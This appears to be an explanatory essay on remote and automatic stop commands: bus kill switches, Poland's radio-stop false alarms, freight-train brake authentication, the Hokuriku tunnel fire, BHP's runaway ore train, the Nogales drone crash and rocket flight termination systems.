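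Some Finnish operators have already taken their Yutong buses offline, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*. But Johanna Wallin of HSL, Helsinki's regional transport authority, says these operators lose remote diagnostics and may have trouble with warranty repairs. In England, which has about 600 Yutong buses, technicians install updates in workshops, according to a summary of a minister's letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). This keeps the maker from changing the software remotely, but it also delays security fixes until each bus comes in.

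Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) reports that Norway's government proposed in August 2026 to let public buyers make exceptions to its zero-emission rule for buses when security requires it. That would widen the choice of suppliers. Breivik and Tjomsland object that switching to diesel would not solve the problem, because modern diesel buses run on software too.

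Norway and Finland count on buses to evacuate people in a crisis. In an evacuation, a command that only prevents the next start could be as harmful as one that stops a moving bus. A bus parked in a depot is normally in a safe state, but not if people need it to escape an approaching fire.

### Controls on the sender, and what they cost in an emergency

The simplest safeguard is to let a stop command take effect only when the vehicle is stationary, which would have kept the Jeep moving. The vehicle has to enforce this itself, using its own wheel-speed sensors, because an intruder who controls the sender's computers can remove any check there. A starter interrupter needs no such check, since a running engine does not use the starter. The drawback of the standstill rule is that the command cannot stop a faulty vehicle while it is moving. An operator watching a driverless car weave along a motorway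 might have to wait half an hour for it to stop, and it might stop somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing.

Requiring two people to approve each command from separate accounts protects against a single stolen password, such as the one in Austin. It would have helped USASF's customers only if the second person had checked the payment records independently. In an emergency, the delay may be too long. A car at 110 km/h travels another 1.8 km in the minute an operator might need to find a colleague, and at night the operator may be working alone.

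A rate limit caps the number of vehicles that can be stopped in a given period. If a dealership can disable at most ten cars a day, an intruder needs ten days to reach 100, and customers will complain long before that. In general, if somebody notices after t days, a limit of L vehicles a day allows at most L × t wrongful stops. The limit doesn't prevent errors that stay below it, such as USASF's three a day. It is also dangerous when a faulty software update affects a thousand cars at once, because the operator then needs to stop them all and the limit prevents it.

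Rate limits and two-person approval therefore work better together than separately. One operator could immediately stop a single vehicle, such as the weaving car, but a second person would have to approve any command that exceeded the limit. An intruder with one password could then stop only a few vehicles. The company would need two qualified people on duty at all hours, which a robotaxi company can afford but a small dealership cannot.

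A local override lets someone at the vehicle undo a wrongful stop, as Nevada's emergency start does. Ruter plans firewalls for a similar purpose, to keep control of the buses local. But a thief could use an override too, and a passenger might restart a driverless car whose brakes have failed. For a safety stop, the override could be a physical control that the driving software cannot operate. It could limit the car to walking pace, which is enough to clear a junction, but it would not help if the car were empty.

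The owner cannot use any of these measures to find out afterwards who sent a command. The company also needs a log that the sender cannot edit, preferably held by somebody else. With a log, the manager in Austin could have seen within minutes that the cars had received commands, and from which account, although it would at first have pointed to the wrong employee. Logging adds almost no delay, provided that the stop doesn't wait for the log to respond. If the log is unavailable, the vehicle should obey anyway and store its own record until the connection returns.

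Ruter plans to delay signals to its buses so that staff can inspect updates first. This is sensible for software updates, but delaying a safety stop would be a serious mistake, so stop commands would need a faster route that bypasses the queue. An attacker would then try to disguise an update as a stop. The receiver can prevent this by accepting only one fixed command on the fast route, and only with a valid digital signature. Without the signature, anyone with a suitable transmitter could send the command, as has happened with some trains.

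## Stop commands and stopped trains on railways

On most trains, a pipe full of compressed air runs from the locomotive to the last wagon, and the brakes come on when the pressure in it falls. Each wagon has its own air tank and a valve connected to the pipe. While the pipe is full, the valve keeps the brakes off and the tank topped up. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, the valve sends air from the tank into a cylinder that presses the brake blocks against the wheels. If a coupling breaks, the hose between the two wagons separates, the pipe empties and both halves of the train brake without any command. George Westinghouse introduced this design in the 1870s, and it is still the classic example of a fail-safe stop.

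Railways can use such a brake because a stopped train is usually safe. The rails keep it in its path, and red signals behind it hold back the next train, so it doesn't face the traffic that endangers a car stopped on a motorway. S in the decision rule is close to zero on most of the line, but it can be much higher on a bridge or in a tunnel.

The air brake works less well on very long trains because the drop in pressure travels along the pipe no faster than sound. In a train 2.9 km long, it takes more than eight seconds to reach the last wagon from the front. At 60 km/h, the train covers about 140 m in that time. The braking force comes from stored air, not from a spring as in a robot arm. Air leaks, so a driver who leaves a train on a slope has to apply handbrakes as well.

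### Poland's radio-stop signal

A Polish train driver who sees an obstacle on the line can send a radio signal, called radio-stop, that applies the emergency brakes of every train within range whose radio is on the same channel. The other drivers don't have to understand a message or make a decision. In August 2023, unauthorized people began using the signal to stop trains.

The first large disruption came near Szczecin, in the north-west, on the night of 25 August. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that more than 20 services were delayed. According to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, traffic stopped at about 23:30 and resumed at about 02:00. On Sunday morning, a false signal stopped five trains at Łapy, near Białystok in the north-east. Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn* reports that they moved off after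 a few minutes, but that another signal stopped five passenger trains in the same region around noon.

False emergency signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions of Poland over one weekend, according to Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that false signals stopped another 25 trains the following Tuesday.

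During some of the incidents, railway staff also heard the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios. A deputy interior minister, Paweł Szefernaker, thought the incidents were an attempt to destabilise the country before October's elections. Niebezpiecznik, a Polish cybersecurity website, wrote that pranks were more likely. It also objected to the word "cyberattack", because the signal is unencrypted and needs no authentication, so the sender doesn't have to break into anything.

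On the Sunday, police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, in a flat in Białystok. Prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that morning, and the charges carry up to eight years in prison. The police force dismissed the older man, an officer, within days, and a court ordered both men held for three months, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). No verdict appears to have been reported.

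### Why the trains obeyed anyone

An unauthenticated signal suits the emergency that radio-stop is meant for. Two trains approaching each other, each at 120 km/h, get 67 m closer every second. If the sender had to spend ten seconds logging in, the trains would be 670 m closer before the brakes came on, which could easily turn a near miss into a collision.

The signal also has to work in every cab. If trains accepted only commands sent with a valid digital key, every railway company would have to keep the right keys in every locomotive, including old and hired ones. A locomotive with an outdated key would not respond to a genuine alarm, even if it were the one heading for the obstacle. An open signal, which needs no key, avoids this problem.

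The false stops mostly cause delays. In TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*, a spokesman for the track operator, PKP PLK, says that passengers were in no danger. The operator's head, Ireneusz Merchel, explains in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the signaller and the driver contact each other immediately after a stop. If the alarm was false, the trains leave within minutes. Polish railway staff therefore check the command after the train has stopped, which is sensible for a machine that can stand still safely.

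Where the train stops can change this. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, from Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW), describes a 57-year-old man who had been using radio-stop to stop trains on Wrocław's bridges for more than a year when officers caught him in the act. ABW says he risked a major transport disaster, a far graver assessment than the track operator's. Both assessments may be right, because passengers who climb out on an embankment can usually walk away from the train, but on a bridge they may have nowhere to stand, and rescuers may struggle to reach them.

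Frequent false alarms also make people less likely to believe a real one. If 99 signals out of 100 are false, a signaller who sees nothing wrong after a minute may send the trains on their way, even when there is something on the track. If nobody nearby admits to sending the signal, the check after the stop still needs to establish who sent it, or at least that the line is clear.

### A new radio that leaves braking to the driver

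Poland is slowly replacing its old railway radio with GSM-R, a digital system that protects calls from eavesdropping and outside interference. The infrastructure ministry told the Senate that PKP PLK signed a contract in 2018 for nearly all of the country's lines (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2023). By December 2023, the contractors had built only about half of the radio sites.

The ministry blamed mistakes in the radio plan by Nokia, the lead contractor, along with permits, inflation and the insolvency of one of Nokia's partners. In a letter to an industry group, PKP PLK (2024) accused the contractors of piling up difficulties instead of looking for solutions. Both accounts come from the customer's side of a dispute that was then in mediation, so they don't establish who was at fault.

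The first lines under the new programme, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, switched to GSM-R in December 2025. Eleven more sections followed in February 2026, bringing the total to about 1,500 km, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). That is about 8% of the 18,570 km the company manages. The company says GSM-R greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms. Developing Telecoms reports that testing was due to begin in August 2026 on the Central Railway Line, one of the country's most important.

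The new radio also has no automatic stop. Its emergency call alerts drivers but is not connected to the brakes. In *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego*, a talk at Poland's Railway Research Institute, Pawlik (2018) pointed out that radio-stop disappears as soon as the old radio is switched off. Connecting the emergency call to the brakes is technically possible but would violate the European specifications for GSM-R.

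Automatic braking across an area was considered for those specifications but rejected. According to Pawlik, the reasons were that it can create danger by stopping trains on viaducts and bridges or in tunnels, that it would disrupt traffic badly, and that railways would have to modify their locomotives and have them approved again. An emergency call can also reach trains 40 to 50 km away, because the network repeats it in neighbouring cells, and most of those trains would have no reason to stop.

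The specifications were meant to make railways rely instead on automatic train protection, which brakes a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast. This argument is weaker in Poland, where the European system that includes such protection covered just over 800 km of line in December 2023. Train protection also cannot respond to a lorry stuck on a level crossing unless the signalling system receives a warning. On a line without radio-stop, a driver who sees the lorry can warn other drivers, but each must hear the call, understand it and brake.

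Pawlik proposed keeping the automatic stop in a separate system, which he called Radiostop 2.0. Each locomotive would track its own position by satellite and motion sensors. A central database would divide the network into areas, so that an alarm would stop only the trains in the area concerned. It would also mark the places where trains should not brake automatically, which would meet the objection about bridges and tunnels. But Radiostop 2.0 would replace a simple radio signal with a system that depends on positioning, a database and a mobile network, any of which could fail in an emergency.

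### The device at the end of American freight trains

Many American freight trains carry a small radio unit on the last wagon. The unit replaced the caboose, the crew car at the rear, and sends data to a matching unit in the locomotive, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025). The locomotive can also signal the rear unit to let air out of the brake pipe. The pressure then falls from both ends of the train, so the last wagons brake sooner, and they still brake if the pipe is blocked partway along.

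In July 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that weak authentication on this radio link could let an attacker send brake commands to the rear unit. A false command could stop the train suddenly or "induce brake failure" (*End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol*, 2025). Brake failure is worse, because a train that has stopped for no reason is usually safe.

A sudden stop can damage a long freight train. If some wagons brake before others, the wagons behind push into them or the wagons ahead pull away, and the force can break a coupling or derail the train. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025), a public record of the flaw, does not list it as one that attackers are known to have used.

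Siemens, one of the affected suppliers, says the weakness lies in the shared protocol and that no software fix is currently planned. The Association of American Railroads is instead working on new equipment and protocols. SecurityWeek reports that the industry had known about the weakness for about 20 years. Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw* (2025) gives 2027 as the target for the replacement, but the date is uncertain because this is a machine-written summary.

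The changeover will be awkward because locomotives and rear units must use the same protocol. If a railway fits new units before all its locomotives are ready, those units will also have to accept the old commands, which an attacker can still use. The new protocol improves security only once each unit stops accepting the old one.

### Authentication against availability

Authentication checks that a command comes from somebody entitled to send it. Availability means the command works whenever a person needs it. Any check can reject a genuine command by mistake, so authenticating stop commands protects against false stops but risks blocking genuine ones.

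Suppose a railway has N genuine emergencies a year and the check wrongly blocks a share a of the commands. Let H be the harm that each blocked command would have prevented. The railway also receives M false commands a year, and each causes harm S. If the check catches all the false commands, it reduces total harm when:

MS > aNH

In a hypothetical example, 500 false stops a year on open track, each causing an average of 0.0001 deaths, would cause 0.05 deaths a year. If there were also 100 genuine emergencies a year, and each unanswered one caused an average of 0.5 deaths, a check that prevented all the false stops would save lives overall only if it blocked fewer than one in 1,000 genuine stop commands. If the false stops all happened on bridges and caused an average of 0.01 deaths each, the check would save lives overall if it blocked fewer than one in ten.

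A modern chip can verify a digital signature in a few milliseconds, during which a train at 160 km/h moves less than half a metre. Genuine commands are less likely to fail because of this delay than because a key has expired, a workshop has installed a replacement radio without loading the keys, or a receiver's clock is wrong, so that it rejects a new message as an old one.

A railway can find many authentication faults before an emergency. The rear unit of a freight train should receive commands only from the locomotive at the front, so the crew can pair the two in the yard. If the keys don't match, the crew finds out before departure. The units can then exchange signed messages throughout the journey. Faults that block a genuine stop command can therefore realistically be kept rare, so the case for authenticating the American device is strong.

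Radio-stop is harder to protect because almost any driver may need to stop almost any other train. Signallers could still send a signed test message to every locomotive each morning, so that those that fail to respond can be repaired. Requiring approval from specific people before each command, as the rules for disabling cars do, would take too long here.

Trains could also respond differently to signed and unsigned commands. A signed command would apply the emergency brakes, while an unsigned one would sound an alarm in the cab and slow the train to, say, 40 km/h until the driver and signaller had spoken. A train slowed from 120 to 40 km/h has a ninth of its original kinetic energy, so this would preserve much of the protection if the signing keys failed. A prankster could still cause delays, but could no longer make a train stop at a chosen place, such as on a bridge.

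The command to release the brakes needs a stricter check than the command to apply them, because a false release on a slope can set a train rolling, while a false stop usually just delays the train by a few minutes. The check before a release can also take longer, since a train that has stopped somewhere safe can stay there until the check is complete.

### A burning train in the Hokuriku Tunnel

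In 1972, a Japanese train crew stopped their train because of a fire, as the rules required, but its location in a tunnel made the emergency much worse. Early on 6 November, the night express Kitaguni was travelling from Osaka to Aomori through the 13.87 km Hokuriku Tunnel. At about 1:10, passengers told a conductor that the dining car was on fire. According to Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*, the operating manual required an emergency stop for a fire in any tunnel, however long. The train stopped at 1:13, 5.3 km from the Tsuruga end.

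The crew could not put the fire out with extinguishers, so they began to uncouple the burning carriage. By about 1:24, they had opened a 60 m gap behind it. They were still trying to separate the carriages in front when the power failed at 1:52, leaving the train unable to move and about 760 passengers in the dark. Radios did not work in the tunnel, and its ventilation relied on passing trains.

A train on the other track picked up some passengers. Others set out on foot, but the smoke forced some of them back into the carriages. Rescue trains came at 2:43 and 6:43 but couldn't get close. The last survivors didn't get out until 2 p.m. Thirty people, including one crew member, died of carbon monoxide poisoning, and 714 were injured.

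Driving on would probably have saved most of them. The far end of the tunnel was about 8.6 km away. At 60 km/h, the train would have reached it in less than nine minutes, at about 1:22, before the crew had finished the first uncoupling. The power did not fail until half an hour after that.

An earlier fire in the same tunnel supports this view. In 1969, the night express Nihonkai caught fire, but its driver kept going while the conductors led passengers to a safer part of the train. Firefighters put the fire out once the train was in the open, and nobody was hurt. Comparing the two fires gives only weak evidence, because the 1969 fire may have been smaller or slower to spread. Japanese National Railways therefore burned carriages in a series of tests after the 1972 disaster, including on a train running through a tunnel, and the results favoured driving a burning train out.

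The railway changed its manual to require crews to drive a burning train out of a tunnel before stopping. It also withdrew the type of dining car that had burned, used less flammable materials in new carriages and provided self-powered rescue vehicles for long tunnels. These other changes matter because the new rule doesn't help if a train can't move.

In 2011, a limited express train filled with smoke in a tunnel on the Sekisho Line in Hokkaido. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* reports that the manuals of all the JR companies, the successors of Japanese National Railways, urged drivers not to stop in tunnels or on bridges but gave no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped there.

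The fail-safe air brake makes such a stop more likely. If a fire burns through a brake hose, the pipe empties and the train stops, even if the driver is trying to reach the tunnel exit. Some railways let the driver override the passengers' emergency brake until the train is out of the tunnel, but the driver can't override a burst hose. Designers therefore need to protect the pipe from fire or keep flammable materials away from it.

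In the Hokuriku Tunnel, p in the decision rule was 1 because everyone knew that the train was on fire. The choice therefore depended only on whether S, the harm of stopping, was greater than F, the harm of continuing. The old manual gave the same instruction for open track and long tunnels, although the harms differ. Stopping is probably no more harmful than continuing on open track, where passengers can climb down into fresh air, but it is almost certainly more harmful deep in a long tunnel if the engine still works.

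### The brakes that let go after an hour

On 5 November 2018, an automatic emergency stop halted a train carrying iron ore to Port Hedland, Western Australia, for the mining company BHP. An hour later, the brakes released. Both the stop and the release worked as designed. The train had 268 wagons, weighed about 42,500 tonnes and was nearly 2.9 km long.

BHP had added electronic controls to the air brakes. A cable along the train carried power and commands to a controller on each wagon. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), explains that this let all the wagons brake at the same moment, which shortened the stopping distance and reduced the forces between wagons. The brake pipe stayed full during an electronic stop, which let the tanks on the wagons keep refilling but also kept the ordinary air brake off.

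At 3:38 a.m., a connector in the cable came apart near the front of the train. The controllers lost contact with the locomotive and applied the emergency brakes, as a heartbeat system should. The train stopped at 3:40 on a 1.5% downhill slope. The controllers behind the separated connector had no power from the cable, so they used their batteries to keep the brakes on.

After 60 minutes, these controllers shut down and released the brakes. An American industry standard specifies this shutdown to save the batteries when a wagon is parked or disconnected. The shutdown leaves the ordinary air brake in control, but that brake holds the train only if somebody has emptied the brake pipe. The driver could have emptied it by moving the brake handle to its pneumatic emergency position, but left the cab without doing so, and the pipe was still full when the controllers shut down.

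The electronic brakes resembled what factories call a category 2 stop, because they needed power to hold the train still. Emptying the brake pipe would have made the stop closer to category 1, because the brakes would no longer have depended on electricity.

Meanwhile, the driver had been walking beside the train in the dark, applying handbrakes one wagon at a time. After 45 minutes, the driver had applied more than 100. At that pace, one person would have needed nearly two hours to do all 268. BHP had sent a maintenance gang to work from the rear, but it mistakenly applied the handbrakes of an empty train on the next track. At about 4:40, the loaded train began to roll with nobody on board.

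The locomotive's train protection system requested the brakes when it detected the movement, again when the train passed a red signal, and again when the train went too fast. The requests had no effect because they went to the electronic brake system, which could no longer reach most of the wagons. The protection system could not empty the brake pipe directly. This was a common-cause failure, since the broken cable had disabled both the brakes and their backup.

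BHP had seen the same fault in March 2017, when another loaded train stopped near the same place and its driver also left the pipe full. That train did not run away. The next day, BHP's maintenance staff reproduced the fault, and the brake supplier confirmed that the brakes on wagons behind a broken cable would release after 60 minutes. BHP amended its instructions the following month. But it did not add the danger to its risk assessment, and the ATSB found that it had not clearly explained to drivers why the handle mattered.

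The driver in 2018 was on a sixth consecutive night shift and was probably tired enough to perform worse, although the ATSB did not conclude that fatigue contributed to the runaway. Either way, the safety of a train this size should not depend on one person remembering one step at 3:40 in the morning. BHP now requires the driver to fill in a form and confirm each step with train control before leaving the cab, and its instructions explain why the driver should use the pneumatic emergency position.

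A valve that emptied the pipe automatically before the controllers shut down would be more reliable than a form. BHP told the ATSB that it had connected the protection system that way for historical reasons and partly to manage other problems, such as derailments. Uneven braking can push wagons off the rails, so this may be a good reason not to empty the pipe while a long train is moving, but it hardly applies once the train has stopped.

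### Derailing the train on purpose

The runaway reached 162 km/h on a line where loaded trains are limited to 60 km/h, so it had more than seven times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. It slowed on a climb and then sped up again. It crossed a road at about 128 km/h and passed another ore train, which had stopped on the neighbouring track after train control told its driver to get out and move to safety.

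Train control was in Perth, more than 1,500 km away, according to SBS's *Brake failure caused BHP train rollaway*. The controllers could not make the train brake, but they could still move the points, the sections of rail that guide a train from one track to another. At about 5:20, they set two crossovers to derail the train by making it switch tracks at far too high a speed. Six minutes later, it reached the first crossover, at Turner South, at 144 km/h, having run about 91 km in total.

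The derailment destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and about 2 km of track, but nobody was hurt. The lead locomotives stayed on the rails and stopped 1.6 km further on.

Letting the train continue would have been risky. It was about 120 km from Port Hedland, or 50 minutes at its current speed, and the line runs mostly downhill towards the town. The train might have slowed on a level stretch or derailed by itself, but the controllers could not have chosen where. Two more trains were ahead, and although their drivers had orders to leave their trains, a collision could have scattered wreckage near people. The controllers could expect a derailment at Turner South to cause enormous damage to property but very little danger to life.

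They could make this choice because someone discovered the runaway early and the line ahead was long and nearly empty. On a busy suburban railway, the train might have reached a station before anyone found a suitable set of points. But where suitable points exist, no fault on board can prevent the stop, because all the equipment needed is in the track.

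## Cutting thrust in the air: a drone at Nogales and the destruct systems of rockets

An aircraft that loses its engine glides or falls, so no value of p in the decision rule justified cutting propulsion over a town. In 2006, an American border patrol drone crashed after its pilot accidentally cut its fuel and could not restore it. Rocket engineers sometimes have to bring a vehicle down on purpose, and the equipment they use is probably the most rigorous independent stop in regular service.

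### The lever that also worked the camera

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). It had a wingspan of 20 m, a maximum weight of about 4.5 tonnes and a single turboprop engine. Its pilot sat at one of two nearly identical consoles in a ground control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. A border patrol agent at the other console operated the drone's camera.

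Each console had a condition lever. On the pilot's console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed it, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the second console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally stood in the middle position, which locked the iris. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly the drone from the second console, and its lever then controlled the fuel.

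The consoles often froze. *Brief of Accident* (2007), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, mentions a log of 16 such lockups since December 2005, including two just before this flight. A technician got the drone into the air by swapping the main processor cards between the consoles. In *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, the NTSB warned that such a swap may move an unsolved problem to the backup.

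Some time after 3 a.m., the pilot's console froze again and he moved to the second one. A checklist required him to match the second console's levers to the first's before transferring control. He did not use it, and later said he had been in a hurry. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. He transferred control at 3:32:57 with the condition lever in the middle position, and four seconds later the console displayed an engine failure warning.

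Nobody in the station understood what had happened. The same alarm tone sounded for every fault, and the technician thought it meant a lost satellite connection. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height, but thought the second console had frozen too. They decided to switch off the ground data terminal, which carried the radio link, so that the drone would start a pre-programmed flight. That flight began with a climb, which was impossible with the engine off.

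An instructor came in shortly afterwards and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the drone had descended behind the terrain and out of radio range. It hit a hillside at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

### Why nobody could restart the engine

The lever cut off the fuel and stopped the engine, leaving the drone on battery power. To save power, the drone automatically switched off several systems, including its satellite link. That link was the backup for the ordinary radio, and the automatic ignition system also needed the link to work. The ordinary radio needed a clear line of sight to the ground station, which the drone lost as it descended. Over flat ground, an aircraft at 3,000 m has a line of sight to an antenna about 195 km away. At 300 m the distance is only 62 km, and mountains shorten it further.

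A single lever position therefore cut the propulsion and, within minutes, every means of restoring it. The designers had apparently not asked which systems the crew would need to reverse an accidental shutdown, though each part of the design made some sense separately. Shedding electrical load, for example, keeps the flight controls working for longer.

The mistake was still reversible for the first two minutes. The NTSB found that the second console had not frozen, and that a pilot who quickly recognised the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine. A Coast Guard crew had done so in July 2004, after switching consoles on a very similar aircraft and cutting off its fuel in the same way. The recorded data from Nogales end at 3:35:03. Switching off the ground terminal would have been reasonable if both consoles had been frozen and the engine had been running, but the fuel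 valve was closed, and switching off the terminal removed the last working link.

A propulsion cut in the air should be easy to reverse, unlike a factory emergency stop, which stays engaged until someone resets it. The equipment for reversing the cut should be the last to lose power. The NTSB recommended that CBP develop a way to restart the engine without line of sight, either automatically or through a backup satellite link.

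The power loss also endangered other aircraft. The drone was flying in a band of airspace between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, which other pilots could enter only after contacting air traffic control. As it sank below that band, it was no longer transmitting its identity and altitude, because it had also switched off its transponder. Controllers in Albuquerque closed the airspace below it at about 3:40. Tucson's approach controllers did the same at 3:52, probably after the crash.

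After the accident, engineers proposed blocking any transfer between consoles whose levers are in different positions. This interlock would have prevented the accident if it could still read the lever's position on a frozen console. A separate, covered switch for the fuel would eliminate the ambiguity.

The smaller MQ-1 Predator carried the same risk. In August 2006, a contractor flying one in Nevada meant to retract the landing gear but pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. The aircraft crashed, causing $1.4 million of damage, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*.

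### Flying on after a lost link

Unlike a factory machine, which stops when it loses its radio signal, a drone has to keep flying, so most large drones carry a lost-link programme, a route that the autopilot follows until the operator regains contact. The Predator's programme first turned it to a preset heading and made it climb at full power for 51 seconds, unless it was already high enough. The drone then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away and followed a loop of stored positions and altitudes.

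This gives the crew time to repair a console or set up another ground station while the drone circles, since a Predator B can stay up for more than 30 hours. It also makes the drone's path predictable, which lets controllers keep other aircraft away. The Albuquerque controllers had seen this drone lose its link several times before. It had then flown at 15,000 feet along a corridor north of Nogales and back to its base, and they expected the same that night.

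The lost-link programme protects against loss of the link, but not against a fault in the engine, navigation system or autopilot, because it needs all three to work. At Nogales, the drone began its lost-link route, but it was gliding without engine power.

The drone's lost-link route had problems even if the engine kept running. The pilot who set up the flight had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it when the drone moved to an area that required a higher one. The drone could have circled 5,000 feet below its protected airspace, where it would also have been harder to reach by radio. A contractor had chosen the points on the route from satellite pictures on a website, some of them up to three years old. Neither the contractor nor CBP used any other method to check whether people lived underneath. CBP also changed its routes without telling air traffic control.

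The route also had no safe end point. The Predator could not land without a link, so if contact never returned, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the loop. The NTSB recommended that the programmed route end in a safe zone for a crash landing.

A safe zone might have helped even with the engine off. The drone took about 17 minutes to descend from roughly 15,000 feet to a hillside at 3,800 feet. At 105 knots, the speed set for a lost-link climb, it would have covered about 55 km in that time. An autopilot programmed with the location of an empty valley within that distance could have steered for it. The harm from cutting propulsion therefore depends partly on whether the aircraft can still be steered to a safe place to come down.

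### The independent stop on a rocket

Launch operators have no time to repair a rocket that goes off course. Its engines may be pushing it towards a town, and if the operators only shut them down, the rocket keeps its speed and falls with any propellant left in its tanks. Operators therefore use a flight termination system, which stops the engines, breaks the vehicle apart or does both.

The traditional destruct system is separate from the equipment that flies the rocket, including the guidance computer, so a guidance fault cannot block the destruct command. It has its own batteries, so it still works if the rocket's main power fails. Its own antennas, on different sides of the body, pick up the command even when the rocket is spinning. Two receivers decode the command independently, and each can set off explosive charges that cut open the propellant tanks. A safety device physically blocks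 the path from the detonators to the charges until the crew arms it before launch.

The ground equipment has to be just as dependable. The American rules, as republished by CustomsMobile, cover the activation switches, the software and linkages behind them, the transmitters, the antennas, the power supply and even the air conditioning, since overheating can disable a transmitter just as a power failure can. On drone test ranges, the decision to end a flight falls to a flight safety officer who, the NTSB notes, works independently of the rest of the team and makes sure that the aircraft stays over the range or can be recovered or terminated.

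### Limits drawn before launch

The officer does not have to judge in the moment how much danger is acceptable. Before launch, engineers draw lines on a map that the rocket's debris must not cross. During the flight, a computer keeps working out where the rocket would land if its thrust ended at that instant. If h is its height, u its upward speed, v its horizontal speed and g the acceleration of gravity, and if air resistance and the curve of the Earth are ignored, the distance to the impact point is:

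x = v × (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

A rocket that lost thrust 20 km up, while climbing at 600 m/s and moving horizontally at 500 m/s, would land about 150 seconds later and 75 km further on. The rocket may still be over the launch site's empty waters when its impact point is already close to a coast.

The impact point also moves much faster than the rocket. If a fault makes this rocket accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², each second adds 10 m/s of sideways speed, which shifts the impact point by 1.5 km over a 150-second fall. If an officer takes three seconds to react, the impact point moves about 4.5 km in that time. Engineers have to set the limits far enough from populated areas to allow for this delay, as well as for wind, tracking errors and the spread of the debris.

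In an autonomous flight safety system, a computer on the rocket decides whether to destroy it. The computer stores the limits, works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and fires the charges if the rocket breaks a rule. The rules are fixed before launch and the computer contains no trained model, so engineers can replay thousands of simulated flights and check that it destroys the right ones.

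The autonomous version needs no radio command, so a lost link or a jammer cannot stop it from acting. It reacts in a fraction of a second, and the operator doesn't need ground transmitters along the whole route. But nobody can overrule it. A human officer who sees a strange reading on one screen can compare it with another, whereas the computer can resolve a conflict between its sensors only in ways its programmers foresaw. A wrong limit in its memory would also go unnoticed unless somebody found it before launch.

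### Why breaking up the rocket can be safer

Destroying a rocket in flight can reduce the danger to people on the ground. A rocket that falls intact can bring tonnes of fuel and oxidiser down together, and they may explode among houses. Opening the tanks at altitude burns or scatters most of the propellant in the air. It also ends the thrust, so the pieces fall in an area that engineers can estimate in advance and keep clear of ships and aircraft. Light pieces fall more slowly than an intact vehicle, but heavy parts such as engines can still kill people.

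By the time a rocket crosses a limit, p in the decision rule is close to 1, and the choice depends on how F compares with S. Suppose, with invented figures, that an errant rocket over the sea has a 1% chance of reaching a coastal town, where it would kill 20 people on average. Letting it fly on would then cause 0.2 expected deaths. If breaking it up over cleared water would cause only 0.0001, breaking it up is clearly better. If the rocket is already above the town and its debris would kill two people on average, breaking it up could be far worse than letting it pass over. The limits therefore have to trigger the break-up early, while the debris will still land somewhere empty.

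This reasoning depends on having nobody on board, and it works poorly late in the climb, when a rocket is moving at several kilometres per second. Two upper stages of SpaceX's Starship rocket broke up over the Caribbean in early 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as ‘mishap’* reports that people saw the debris from Florida, the Bahamas and several Caribbean islands, and that airspace closures reached as far north as Orlando. At such speeds, heavy and light fragments spread along a very long strip, and no operator can keep all of it empty for long.

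### How to show that a stop works 999 times in 1,000

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches under Part 450 of its regulations, which is stricter when a failure could do more harm. The measure of harm in FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025) is conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. If that number is above 0.01 in areas outside the operator's control, an operator that relies on ending the flight needs a "highly reliable" flight safety system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough. For this second class of system, according to CustomsMobile's *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*, no credible fault may increase the risk to the public.

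A highly reliable system must have a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. It should fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the evidence for this must be strong enough that a less reliable system would be unlikely to produce it.

The most direct evidence would be a long series of trials without a failure. If the system works with probability R each time and the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability Rⁿ. A system that only just misses the standard, with R slightly below 0.999, should have at most a 5% chance of passing. So n has to satisfy:

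0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The operator would need 2,995 trials without a failure. With one failure, the number rises to about 4,740. A target of 0.975 would require only 119 trials without a failure, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.975) is about 118.3. Cutting the permitted failure rate by a factor of 25 therefore makes the test about 25 times as long.

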